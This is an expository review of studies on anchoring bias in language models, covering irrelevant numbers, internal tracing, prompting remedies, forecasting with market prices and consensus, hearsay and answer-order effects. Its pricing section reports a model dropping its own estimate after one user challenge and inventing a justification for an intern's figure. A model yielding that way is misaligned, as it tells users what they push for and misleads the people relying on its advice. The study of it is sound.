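Owusu and Feldman adapted 50 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments to test the effect of an unrelated number. One prompt reads "The slot machine stopped on 79" and then asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died (he was 78). Another version replaces 79 with 64, and a control version has only the question. The researchers computed the probability of nine candidate answers between 64 and 79, rather than having the models write an answer, and rescaled the nine probabilities to sum to one.

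The experiments used six small open models, three based on Llama with 8 billion parameters and three based on Qwen with 7 billion. Each family has a *base* model trained only to continue text, an *instruction-tuned* model trained further to follow requests, and a *distilled* model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

The measure of the shift is *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

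$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\bigl|P(y_i\mid\text{anchor})-P(y_i\mid\text{control})\bigr|$$

Suppose the control prompt gives the ages 76, 77, 78 and 79 probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the high anchor changes these to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Ages 76 and 78 each lose 0.1 and 79 gains 0.2, so a fifth of the probability has moved to a different answer and the distance is 0.2. The average answer rises only from 77.5 to 77.9, and 78 is still the most probable. The distance ignores direction, but in a separate check, 82.5% of the shifts went toward the anchor.

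Owusu and Feldman found that a model's certainty predicted the size of the shift, but its accuracy did not. They defined certainty as the probability of the top candidate in the control prompt, and accuracy as how close the model's average answer came to the truth. When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the distance was about 0.04 smaller. After they accounted for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference, and the result held when they extended the test to 99 questions. Knowledge can still matter, because a model is usually surer of what it knows. But a model appears to be about as hard to move when it is sure of a wrong answer as when it is sure of the right one.

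However, accuracy had little chance to make a difference in this test. Every candidate answer to the Gandhi question is within 14 years of the truth, so even the least knowledgeable model couldn't be very wrong.

The link with certainty is also partly arithmetic. Suppose the slot-machine sentence triples the weight of the anchor's candidate relative to the others. If all nine candidates start out equal, the anchor's probability rises from 0.11 to 0.27, an increase of 0.16. If another candidate holds 0.9 and the remaining eight share the rest equally, the same tripling raises the anchor's probability from 0.0125 to 0.037, an increase of 0.02. Applying Bayes' rule to weak evidence would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't imply that confident models are better at recognizing an irrelevant number. But even without knowing the true value, users can take a widely spread probability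 as a warning that the estimate is more likely to be sensitive to stray numbers.

High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones, especially when the model was moderately certain. In the instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% of the shifts after a high anchor were toward it. After a low anchor, the share was 64% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, so Qwen's answers shifted toward the low anchor no more often than away from it. The placement of the anchors might explain some of this asymmetry. In the Gandhi question, the high anchor is one year from the truth and the low anchor is 14 years from it, so candidates near the high anchor may start with more probability. Tripling the weight of a candidate that starts at 0.10 adds 0.15 to its probability, while tripling the weight of one that starts at 0.01 adds only 0.02.

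Owusu and Feldman also report that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pooled the models, the two base models showed almost no link and the other four showed a clear one. Individual models don't consistently show this pattern. For Llama, one standard deviation of certainty lowered the distance by almost the same amount before and after instruction tuning (0.055 and 0.053). For Qwen, the figure rose from 0.023 to 0.084 with instruction tuning but was only 0.017 in the distilled model, which descends from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models express confidence on different scales, which would hide the link in pooled data. Post-training may therefore do more to make certainty comparable between models than to strengthen its link with resistance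 within each model.

### Tracing the anchor inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. *Attention* components carry information from one token's position to another, and *feed-forward* components transform each position separately. Researchers can change the hidden states while the model runs and see how this affects the answer.

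Huang and colleagues did this with *activation patching* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first ran a prompt and recorded all the hidden states. Then they added random noise to the tokens of interest, including the anchor, which altered the output. In a third run, they kept the noise but copied back one recorded state, at one token and one layer. If this brings the output closer to the original, the restored state carries information that the answer depends on.

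The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in layers before the middle of the network. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" hardly mattered, and the subject of the question generally mattered at least as much as the anchor. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises while the model is still assembling tokens into meanings. But attention may have copied the number to other positions by the middle layers, in which case restoring it at its original position after that would have no effect. The experiment also covered only ten questions, all of which had already shown anchoring in this one model.

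*Attribution* works from outside the model, dividing responsibility for an output among the parts of the prompt. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo split each prompt into four fields (the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor) and tested all 16 combinations of present and absent fields. The anchor's *Banzhaf value* for a candidate answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations of the other fields. If there were only one other field, and adding the anchor raised the log-probability by 0.2 without that field and by 0.6 with it, the value would be 0.4.

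These values often did not match what the models did. GPT-Neo-125M mostly gave higher estimates after the high anchor, yet the anchor's average contribution was often smaller with the high number than with the low one. The averaging can explain this, because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 candidates from 0% to 100%, so a number that made every percentage equally more likely would get a large value without favouring any of them. Some of the 16 combinations are also broken text, such as one that says a roulette wheel "landed on" without giving a number. The method shows that a model's output depends on the anchor, but not how the model uses it, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

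In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked further inside the models. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and gave them to base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama. Their control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so any difference comes from the number rather than the rest of the sentence. They measured the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the anchor's option, and this margin shrank in all four models when the anchor was present.

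They then estimated how much each component, and each connection between components, contributed to the shrinkage. To check the ranking, they kept the top-ranked parts as they were in the control run and overwrote everything else with values from the anchored run. Suppose the margin is 3 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run. If keeping a set of connections brings it to 2.6, that set has recovered (2.6 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 80%, of the loss. On average across set sizes, the top-ranked connections recovered 84% to 97% of the loss, and the top-ranked components recovered 36% to 71%.

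The researchers take this to mean that pathways between components carry the effect, rather than a few "biased" components. That is plausible, but connections are finer units than components and also do better in tests of other behaviours, so the gap is weak evidence about anchoring in particular. The comparison between model families is more informative. The important connections were in the early layers of Llama but in the middle to late layers of Qwen, so Huang and colleagues' early-layer result, which came from a Llama model, does not hold for language models in general.

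Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top-ranked connections, and connections chosen for one worked nearly as well for the other. A repair that blocked one kind of pull might therefore block both. But it might not keep working after further training. With a low anchor, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the loss, but a set of the same size chosen from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%.

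The multiple-choice format limits these findings. The number from the slot machine reappears among the options, so the pathways may partly serve to recognize a repeated number, which a free estimate doesn't require. The number of options also affects whether anchoring appears. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 66% of questions showed the expected pull in both directions with nine options, but only 2% did with two.

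### Human explanations and model data

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In 1997 Strack and Mussweiler proposed another explanation, *selective accessibility*. To judge whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, a person considers whether 2,500 could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as the length of the coast. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person makes an estimate. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and Huys argued that stopping early can be a rational use of limited computation, because each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before.

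The link between certainty and anchoring fits all of these explanations. Someone who stops adjusting at the first plausible value stops sooner if many values seem plausible, and someone who knows little depends more on whatever comes to mind. Owusu and Feldman see a possible parallel with rational use of computation, but their result can't distinguish it from the other explanations or from the simple arithmetic of probabilities.

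A better test is to vary how long a model works on its answer. If anchoring comes from stopping adjustment too soon, longer work should move the answer further from the anchor. The evidence on reasoning, discussed below, gives this prediction little support. Anchoring also appears when a model answers without writing out any reasoning, as in Owusu and Feldman's experiment. Adjustment could still happen inside the model's layers, but none of the studies of model internals shows an estimate that starts at the anchor and moves away from it.

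The comparison question is central to the selective accessibility account. The patching experiment offers some support for this account, since the words "higher" and "lower" affected the output, which Huang and colleagues read as a shallow form of the human process. However, the slot-machine prompts shift small models' outputs without containing a comparison. None of these studies directly tested whether a high anchor makes a model more likely to produce facts that fit a large value.

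The data are also compatible with an explanation that needs no human parallel. In ordinary text, a number that appears shortly before a quantity is often related to it, so a model trained to predict text would predict better by giving recent numbers some extra probability. This would produce a pull even without any comparison, a stronger pull under uncertainty, and near-copying when the model has learned nothing about the quantity. Larger models would be less affected by stray numbers if they had learned better when a number is relevant. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is simpler than supposing that a network searches its memory in a biased way before it has written anything.

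### Warnings, reflection and a second anchor

The simplest way to reduce the pull is to add an instruction to the prompt. Lou and Sun tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, using 12 questions from a prediction game and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then a forecast by a person from the game, either 60°F or 76°F. They asked each question 30 times and compared the usual prompt with four alternatives, which told the model to reason step by step, state general principles first, ignore the forecast, or reflect on its answer and correct it.

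None of the four strategies helped much. The gap between GPT-4o's average answers, divided by the gap between the forecasts, has a median of about 0.95 with the usual prompt. Calculated from the published averages, the median is 0.94 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.90 with principles, 0.97 with the instruction to ignore the forecast and 0.86 with reflection. The instruction to ignore the forecast may have been less effective because it described the forecast as an expert's.

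Huang and colleagues used the SynAnchors questions to test a wider set of remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions on which each model was anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| "Think carefully and cautiously" | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| A relevant background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to rethink the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
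| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting independent criteria before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

With about 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little. The clearest improvement came from asking Llama how it would judge the question without a reference value, then asking for the answer. All of the gain was in the comparison test, where the rate fell from 38.3% to 19.0%. With unrelated numbers, this remedy raised the rate slightly for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. A prompt that warns about a "reference value" may draw the model's attention to a slot machine it would otherwise have ignored. The background facts could backfire for a similar reason, since they can also contain numbers, such as the number of households in the United Kingdom.

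Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both forecasts at once. On eight of the 12 questions, the two forecasts lay on either side of the answer the model gave without them, and it gave almost exactly that answer again when the prompt included both. On one of these, it answered 3,078 without any forecast, about 2,695 with one, about 3,738 with the other, and 3,078 with both. On the other four questions, both forecasts lay on the same side of the model's original answer, and the method failed. On one of these, the model answered 234,700 without forecasts and about 453,500 with both, close to the midpoint of the answers it gave with each forecast alone.

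The model appears to have settled near the middle of the numbers it was shown, so the method works only if the middle is close to the right answer. A user who has only one suspicious number must make up a second to offset it, and that choice largely determines the result. If the first number is 900, a second number of 300 puts the middle at 600, and 100 puts it at 500. Unless the second number comes from an independent source, the user has just replaced the original anchor with one of their own choosing. Lou and Sun also judged success by whether the model returned to its earlier answer, not by how close it came to the truth, so a forecast that improved the estimate would count as a source of bias.

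### Whether reasoning models are anchored less

Reasoning models often seem less anchored, even though telling a model to reason step by step does so little. The two reasoning models in the SynAnchors test had the lowest anchoring rates, and Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its reasoning less often on questions where it was not anchored. They infer that other considerations dilute the anchor's influence. The cause could equally run the other way, because a model that can already estimate the answer well has less reason to discuss the anchor.

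Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found that a reasoning model was less affected by an anchor, this time in simulated haggling. One model sold another an item drawn from 161 online listings. In some negotiations the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. They scored the buyer's result on a scale where 1 means paying the buyer's target price and 0 means paying the most the buyer should accept. High opening offers lowered the buyer's score by 0.41 points for Qwen2.5 and by 0.26 for QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. For an apartment with a seller's target of $2,550 and a buyer's target of $1,530, this means Qwen2.5 would pay about $290 more and QwQ about $190 more.

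OpenAI's models did not show this advantage. The reasoning model o1 lost 0.40 points and GPT-4o lost 0.38. o1 did better than GPT-4o only when the researchers warned the buyer about the seller's tactic, losing 0.20 against 0.32. The warning removed between a sixth and a half of the loss in the four models without long reasoning. Unlike an irrelevant number, however, an opening offer gives some indication of what the seller hopes to get. A seller told to start high may also bargain harder throughout, so these losses measure negotiating skill as well as anchoring.

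A more controlled experiment, however, found that more thinking did not reliably reduce anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied how long seven models could think about 30 management scenarios from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five of which tested anchoring. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which could each run with thinking on or off, so differences in training could not distort the comparison. All seven models' answers moved toward the anchor, by 16% of the answer scale on average. More thinking did not reliably reduce any of the other five biases in the study either, and across all six, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

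The experiment covered only a narrow range of thinking lengths, though. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude used about 620 on average at the highest limit and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit and could not run without thinking. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred tokens of thought did not remove anchoring, but it did not test a model that works on a forecast for an hour. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced the pull in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 1.5% of the scale, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

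These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of questions. Reasoning helps with some SynAnchors questions because the model can work out an answer without the anchor. For example, it can estimate the water used by avocado growers from the size of the harvest and the water needed per kilogram. A management scenario with no fact to retrieve may not allow this, so further reasoning may only revisit the same information, including the anchor. In Lou and Sun's questions, the anchor was a forecast that may have deserved some weight, so careful reasoning would not necessarily reduce its influence. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step also differs from using a model trained to reason at length.

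So it would be unwise to rely on longer reasoning as a general cure for anchoring, though it is more promising for quantities that a model can work out from their parts. A remedy that has worked elsewhere should still be tested on the task at hand, because biases that researchers reduce in one context often return in another, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026).

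### Removing the number from the prompt

Telling a model to ignore a number may not remove the number's influence, because the model still computes every later token from a prompt that contains it. To comply fully, the model would have to work out what it would have answered without the number. People also find this hard, and warnings do not reliably protect them from anchors.

Deleting the anchor changes the input, so it doesn't rely on persuading the model to ignore the number. If two prompts differ only in their anchors, deleting the anchors makes the prompts identical, and the model assigns each answer the same probability in both cases. The anchoring index is then zero for weak and strong models alike, apart from random variation between samples.

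A model can remove an anchor itself if it can send a censored prompt to a fresh copy. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) tested this approach on race and gender rather than numbers, giving models access to their own API so that they could call a copy that had not seen the original prompt. Using the blinded copy's answers eliminated the bias, which instructions alone had not done. But when told to ignore race and gender, a Qwen model called its copy only 30% of the time and a GPT model only 24%. It is therefore better to build the deletion into the elicitation protocol than to leave it to the model.

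For numerical estimates, removing an anchor means making a new call, rather than adding a turn to the same conversation, and including the question and the relevant facts but not the suspect number. If another model does the editing, it should delete the number without describing it, since a phrase such as "a surprisingly high figure" would still reveal part of the anchor. Someone must first decide that the number is worthless as evidence, as a slot-machine result would be, because deleting an informative number such as a market price could remove the best evidence in the prompt.

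## When the number in the prompt is evidence: market prices, consensus forecasts and hearsay

A number in the prompt that carries real information should change the model's estimate. The size of the change should depend on how accurate the model's estimate would be without it, how accurate the number is, and how correlated their errors are.

### How far an estimate should move

Let $x$ be the model's own estimate, with a typical error of $\sigma_x$, and $y$ the reported number, with a typical error of $\sigma_y$. Assume that neither is systematically too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. A combined estimate with weight $w$ on the reported number is $(1-w)x+wy$, and its expected squared error is

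$$E(w)=(1-w)^2\sigma_x^2+w^2\sigma_y^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

This is a *precision-weighted average*, because each estimate counts in proportion to its precision, $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose a model puts next month's sales at 100 units and is typically off by 20, while a trade analyst has published a forecast of 130 and is typically off by 10. The best weight on the analyst's forecast is $20^2/(20^2 + 10^2) = 0.8$, so the model should answer 124, with a typical error of about 9. Answering 106 implies a weight of only 0.2 and a typical error of 16, while copying the 130 implies a weight of 1 and a typical error of 10. In this case, underusing the forecast adds far more error than overusing it.

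Measuring the weight a model actually used requires its estimate from a separate call that left the number out. The weight is the distance the estimate moved divided by the distance between $x$ and $y$. If a model gives the same weight to a high and a low number, this weight equals the anchoring index. The ideal index is 0 for a random number, whose $\sigma_y$ is infinite, and 0.8 for the analyst's forecast.

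Unrelated errors are rare in practice, since models and analysts read much the same news. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the best weight becomes

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_x^2-\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}$$

With $\rho=0.5$ in the sales example, $w^*$ is exactly 1, so the model's estimate adds nothing and the model should copy the analyst's forecast. The formula also gives the same weight however far apart the two numbers are, which is unwise if the source may be wrong. For example, a published forecast of 13,000 units is more likely to be a misprint than real information about sales.

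For probabilities, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, sets out a similar rule on the scale of log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. It combines the average of $K$ runs of a model with the crowd's forecast and gives the model the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{K\tau^2}{K\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the runs disagree and $\tau^2$ how far the right forecast tends to lie from the crowd's. Say the crowd is at 80%, five runs average 50%, and $\tau^2$ is 0.25. If the runs disagree widely ($\sigma^2=1$), the combined forecast is 65%. If they nearly agree ($\sigma^2=0.1$), it is 53%. The weakness of this rule is that five runs of one model can agree because they all make the same mistake. A record of past errors is a safer guide to a model's precision than agreement between its runs.

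### Market prices and crowd forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested how such prices affect a forecasting system in which several copies of a model search the news and another copy reconciles their forecasts. The test used 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events.

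| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 |
| Model without search, price in the prompt | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search, price in the prompt | 0.075 |

Including the price improved the forecasts both with and without search. But the model without search put too little weight on the price, since it would have scored better by repeating it. The model with search did better by departing from the price. Alur and colleagues point out that the best language-model forecaster in ForecastBench's original evaluation also put too little weight on the price it was given, and scored 0.109.

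Alur and colleagues also estimated the best weights directly, by finding the mixture of system forecast and market price that came closest to the actual outcomes. This method accounts for errors the two share. On 1,610 harder forecasts from actively traded markets, the best weights were 0.67 for the market and 0.33 for the system. The mixture scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the market and 0.126 for the system, so combining the market price with a less accurate forecast can still improve on the price alone. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the weights were 0.14 for the market and 0.87 for the system. But the system's score in that comparison, 0.075, matches that of the version with the price in its prompt. Its forecasts therefore apparently included the price already, so the market's low weight doesn't show that the price was nearly worthless.

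The exact weights matter less than one might think. If $B_m$ and $B_s$ are the Brier scores of market and system, a mixture scores

$$B(w)=w^2B_m+(1-w)^2B_s+2w(1-w)C$$

where $C$ is the average product of their errors. The published scores for the harder questions imply a $C$ of about 0.096, and with that value a plain 50–50 average would have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted mixture.

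In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and let them revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts would have been more accurate than the revisions.

The same arithmetic can roughly check whether this still holds for the 76 ForecastBench questions. If the errors of model and market overlap there in the same proportion as on the harder questions, averaging the price with the forecast of the model without search would score about 0.096, better than the 0.103 it got with the price in its prompt. For the model with search, averaging would score about 0.082, worse than the 0.075 it got with the price in its prompt. This is only suggestive, because the questions are few and the overlap is assumed, but it would make sense.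 A model with search may be able to find news that explains why the price differs from its own forecast, whereas a model without search has little basis for choosing how much weight to give the price.

Murphy gave four search-based systems the crowd's number and tested whether they could beat it on up to 200 market questions. Scores are on the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Murphy's own agent scored 83.8 and the crowd 81.5. That gap could be chance, since the agent was 0.1 points behind on one half of the questions and 5.1 ahead on the other. Two of the other systems, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, scored slightly below the crowd on the half they answered. Murphy reports that adding the crowd's number improved the agent substantially on market questions, so much of the apparent skill of such systems may come from the number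 they are shown.

Murphy also tried replacing the agent's judgment with explicit arithmetic. Starting from the market price, or from 50% where there was none, a model rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Murphy then used the ratio of the two ratings to update the forecast by Bayes' rule. The best version worked only after Murphy shrank every update to 35% of its size. It scored 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting point and 70.4 for the agent's own updating. Murphy chose the 35% on the same 80 questions, so 65.7 overstates how well the method works. The model's ratings did not measure the strength of the evidence well enough for Bayes' rule to produce good forecasts.

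### Analyst consensus

The consensus forecast for a company's earnings is the average of professional analysts' published forecasts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, gave 13 open models a company's quarterly report, data on its finances and a summary of the analysts' forecasts, and asked for next quarter's earnings per share. In one format, the model wrote its forecast directly. In the other, it wrote an adjustment, which the researchers added to the consensus, and the prompt told the model to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the report gave strong reasons to move. Both prompts included the consensus, so the experiment measured the effect of making it the starting point, not the effect of revealing it.

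The share of the model's forecasts within the range of the analysts' forecasts rose from 41.1% to 59.5%. This share doesn't measure accuracy. A model that always made zero adjustment to the analysts' average would score 100%, because an average can't fall outside that range. Accuracy seemed to get worse, as the average error against reported earnings rose by 10.8.

A few extreme cases probably dominate that last average. The format limited adjustments to between −3 and 3, so if the models stayed within that range and the figure is in dollars per share, the consensus itself must have been wrong by at least 7.8 dollars on average, which is implausible for the quarterly earnings of ordinary companies. The share of cases in which a model beat the median analyst barely changed (up 1.2 points, which could be chance), while the share in which it beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. The adjustment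 format made forecasts more conventional and led to fewer of the best ones, but the evidence that it made the typical forecast worse is weak.

A number that is good evidence for one question about a company can be useless for another. Wang and colleagues found that the analysts' summary did not help with a different task, ranking companies by how their shares would move after the report. Adding the summary to the report changed the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by −0.0003 on average, whereas adding data on how each company compared with others raised it by 0.0089.

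### Something learned and something said

A careful reader gives a secondhand report less weight than an established fact. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models do the same when the evidence is a sentence instead of a number. A prompt describes a scene and asks how likely a statement about it is. For example, the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, and the statement is that it has rained. A separate call adds a sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely, such as news of a water-splashing festival nearby. The added sentence comes after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

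Jhang tested 15 configurations, each pairing a model with a way of running it, on 120 or 240 scenes each. The table shows how many percentage points the probability moved in the marked direction when the sentence was presented as something learned, and how much of that movement disappeared when it was presented only as something someone had said.

| Configuration | Movement when learned | Lost when said | Share lost |
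|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.8 | 7.6 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 37% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19.2 | 5.6 | 29% |
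| Qwen3-8B, through an online service | 18.7 | 3.8 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 | none |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 18.6 | 2.0 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Xing4.0-29B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 16% |

The loss was statistically reliable in 13 of the 15, all but gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. The two entries for Qwen3-8B show that small differences between rows mean little.

The annotators marked only directions, so Jhang makes no claim about how large the loss should be. But if a speaker is right with probability $r$ and their report is otherwise uninformative, the report should move the listener's probability $r$ times as far as the fact itself would. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss of 21% would then correspond to assuming that an anonymous speaker is right 79% of the time, which is not absurd.

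However, reporting did not shrink all movements alike, as a uniform discount for hearsay would. In OLMo-2-7B, sentences that supported the statement lost two-thirds of their effect when reported, while sentences that undermined it lost none. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the undermining sentences lost the most. Reporting also made movements in the wrong direction more common in all seven configurations for which Jhang gives the figures (from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol), which a discount would not explain. The models do respond to the source on average, but they are not reliable enough to apply a consistent discount to a particular report.

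### Suggestions made before or after the estimate

The source of a suggested figure matters in business advice too. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a price for a premium T-shirt that costs 12 dollars to make. Without a suggested price, the models' recommendations averaged about 64 and 57 dollars respectively. In one design, the prompt mentioned that an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey or another source had suggested a certain price. In the other, the model gave its price first, and the user then replied "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and cited the suggestion.

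When the suggestion came first, Claude Haiku 4.5 roughly followed the weighting formula. Its average price moved 23% of the way to a suggested 52 dollars when the suggestion came from an intern, and 68% when it came from McKinsey. Averaged over all sources, the weight was about 0.45 for suggestions of 52 or 78 dollars, 0.15 for 100 dollars, 0.05 for 160 dollars and almost zero for 1,000 dollars. GPT-5.4 Mini gave a suggestion of 70 dollars a weight of almost 0.9 regardless of who made it. It also raised its average price by 3.6 dollars after a suggestion of 58 dollars, its own usual answer, although a weighted average would have left the price unchanged.

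The next table shows how often each model gave exactly the suggested price. Where two prices appear, the first is for Claude and the second for GPT.

| Suggested price | Claude, before | Claude, after one challenge | GPT, before | GPT, after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 7.0% | 32.1% |
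| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After a single challenge at moderate prices, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its own estimate almost entirely, and the source of the price hardly mattered any more. It accepted the intern's price of 52 dollars 99% of the time. In one conversation, it raised its estimate from 48 to 160 dollars because an intern said so, and wrote a new justification for the higher price. After up to five challenges, it had accepted 160 dollars in 83% of conversations.

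Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a later challenge moves both models more than an earlier suggestion. For GPT-5.4 Mini, this depends on whether near matches are counted, because the model tends to settle near a suggested price without matching it. When 70 dollars was suggested initially, 85% of its answers came within 2 dollars of that price, compared with about 69% after up to five challenges. At 47 dollars, the challenges had the larger effect, bringing about 72% of answers that close, compared with 49% for the initial suggestion. The dramatic result therefore comes from one small model and a single T-shirt, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

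The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing either, because only the later message expresses doubt, and a model may take the doubt as a polite instruction to change the price. Sending a neutral "an intern suggested 52 dollars" after the first answer would separate the effect of timing from the effect of doubt. But the same evidence should get the same weight whether it arrives before or after the first estimate, so Claude's jump from a weight of 0.45 to nearly 1 can't be a response to the evidence alone.

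### When to withhold the number

The case for withholding the outside number from the model is strongest when the model can't investigate why its own estimate differs, for example because it has no search. The case is also strong when the forecaster wants a second opinion, because an estimate made after seeing the market price isn't an independent check on the market, and agreement between the two proves little.

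A forecaster who withholds the number from the model combines it with the model's estimate afterwards by formula. A model that can search may still find the number, so Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. A forecaster with a record of past questions can fit the weights to their outcomes. Otherwise, equal weights are a reasonable start unless one source is clearly much better. If the model's estimate is 40% and a busy market's price is 60%, equal weights give 50%, and the two-thirds market weight from the harder questions gives 53%. Any recalibration of the model's forecasts should come before the two are combined, because it changes the forecasts' accuracy and so the weight they should get.

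Showing the number is better if it helps the model find or interpret other evidence, as it may have done for the AIA Forecaster with search. A forecaster can check this by running past questions with and without the number, then scoring the informed forecast against the blind forecast combined with the number. If the informed forecast scores better, it should normally be used unchanged, because averaging the price in again would count it twice. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the fitted mixture scored 0.079 on questions left out of the fit, slightly worse than the 0.075 of the informed forecast alone.

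A number that comes up mid-conversation should be treated the same way. The user can keep the model's first answer and combine it with that number separately, instead of asking the model whether it is sure.

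## The order of questions and answer options

An estimate can change even if the information in the prompt stays the same. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a bill will pass the Senate and whether it will become law. The forecaster can list "Yes" before or after "No", put either question first in a conversation, and ask both questions in one call or each in a separate call. People often call the effects of all these choices order effects, but they need different remedies. Separate calls keep the answer to one question from influencing the other, but the model may still favour whichever option comes first, and it can't check its two answers for consistency. Order may also matter within a single estimate, such as when a model gives its confidence before its answer or its range before its best guess.

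### Answer options

In 2023, several groups gave language models questions from human surveys and found that the layout of the options could decide the answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and recorded the token probabilities of the labels "A", "B" and so on. They repeated this with the options rearranged under the labels. If a model's answers depended only on content, it would pick "A" half the time, on average, in a two-option question. All the models deviated substantially from this, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Averaged over the arrangements, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

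Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, reversed the options for questions on which GPT-3.5 had been almost unanimous. In one of them, the model chose between a 1% chance of kissing a favourite movie star and a 1% chance of $50. All 520 calls chose the kiss when it came first, but only 54% did when it came last. When asked about its politics, the model called itself strongly conservative in over 99% of calls and, with the scale reversed, strongly liberal in over 99%. Near-unanimous answers can therefore come from the order of the options instead of a settled view, although six of the nine survived the reversal.

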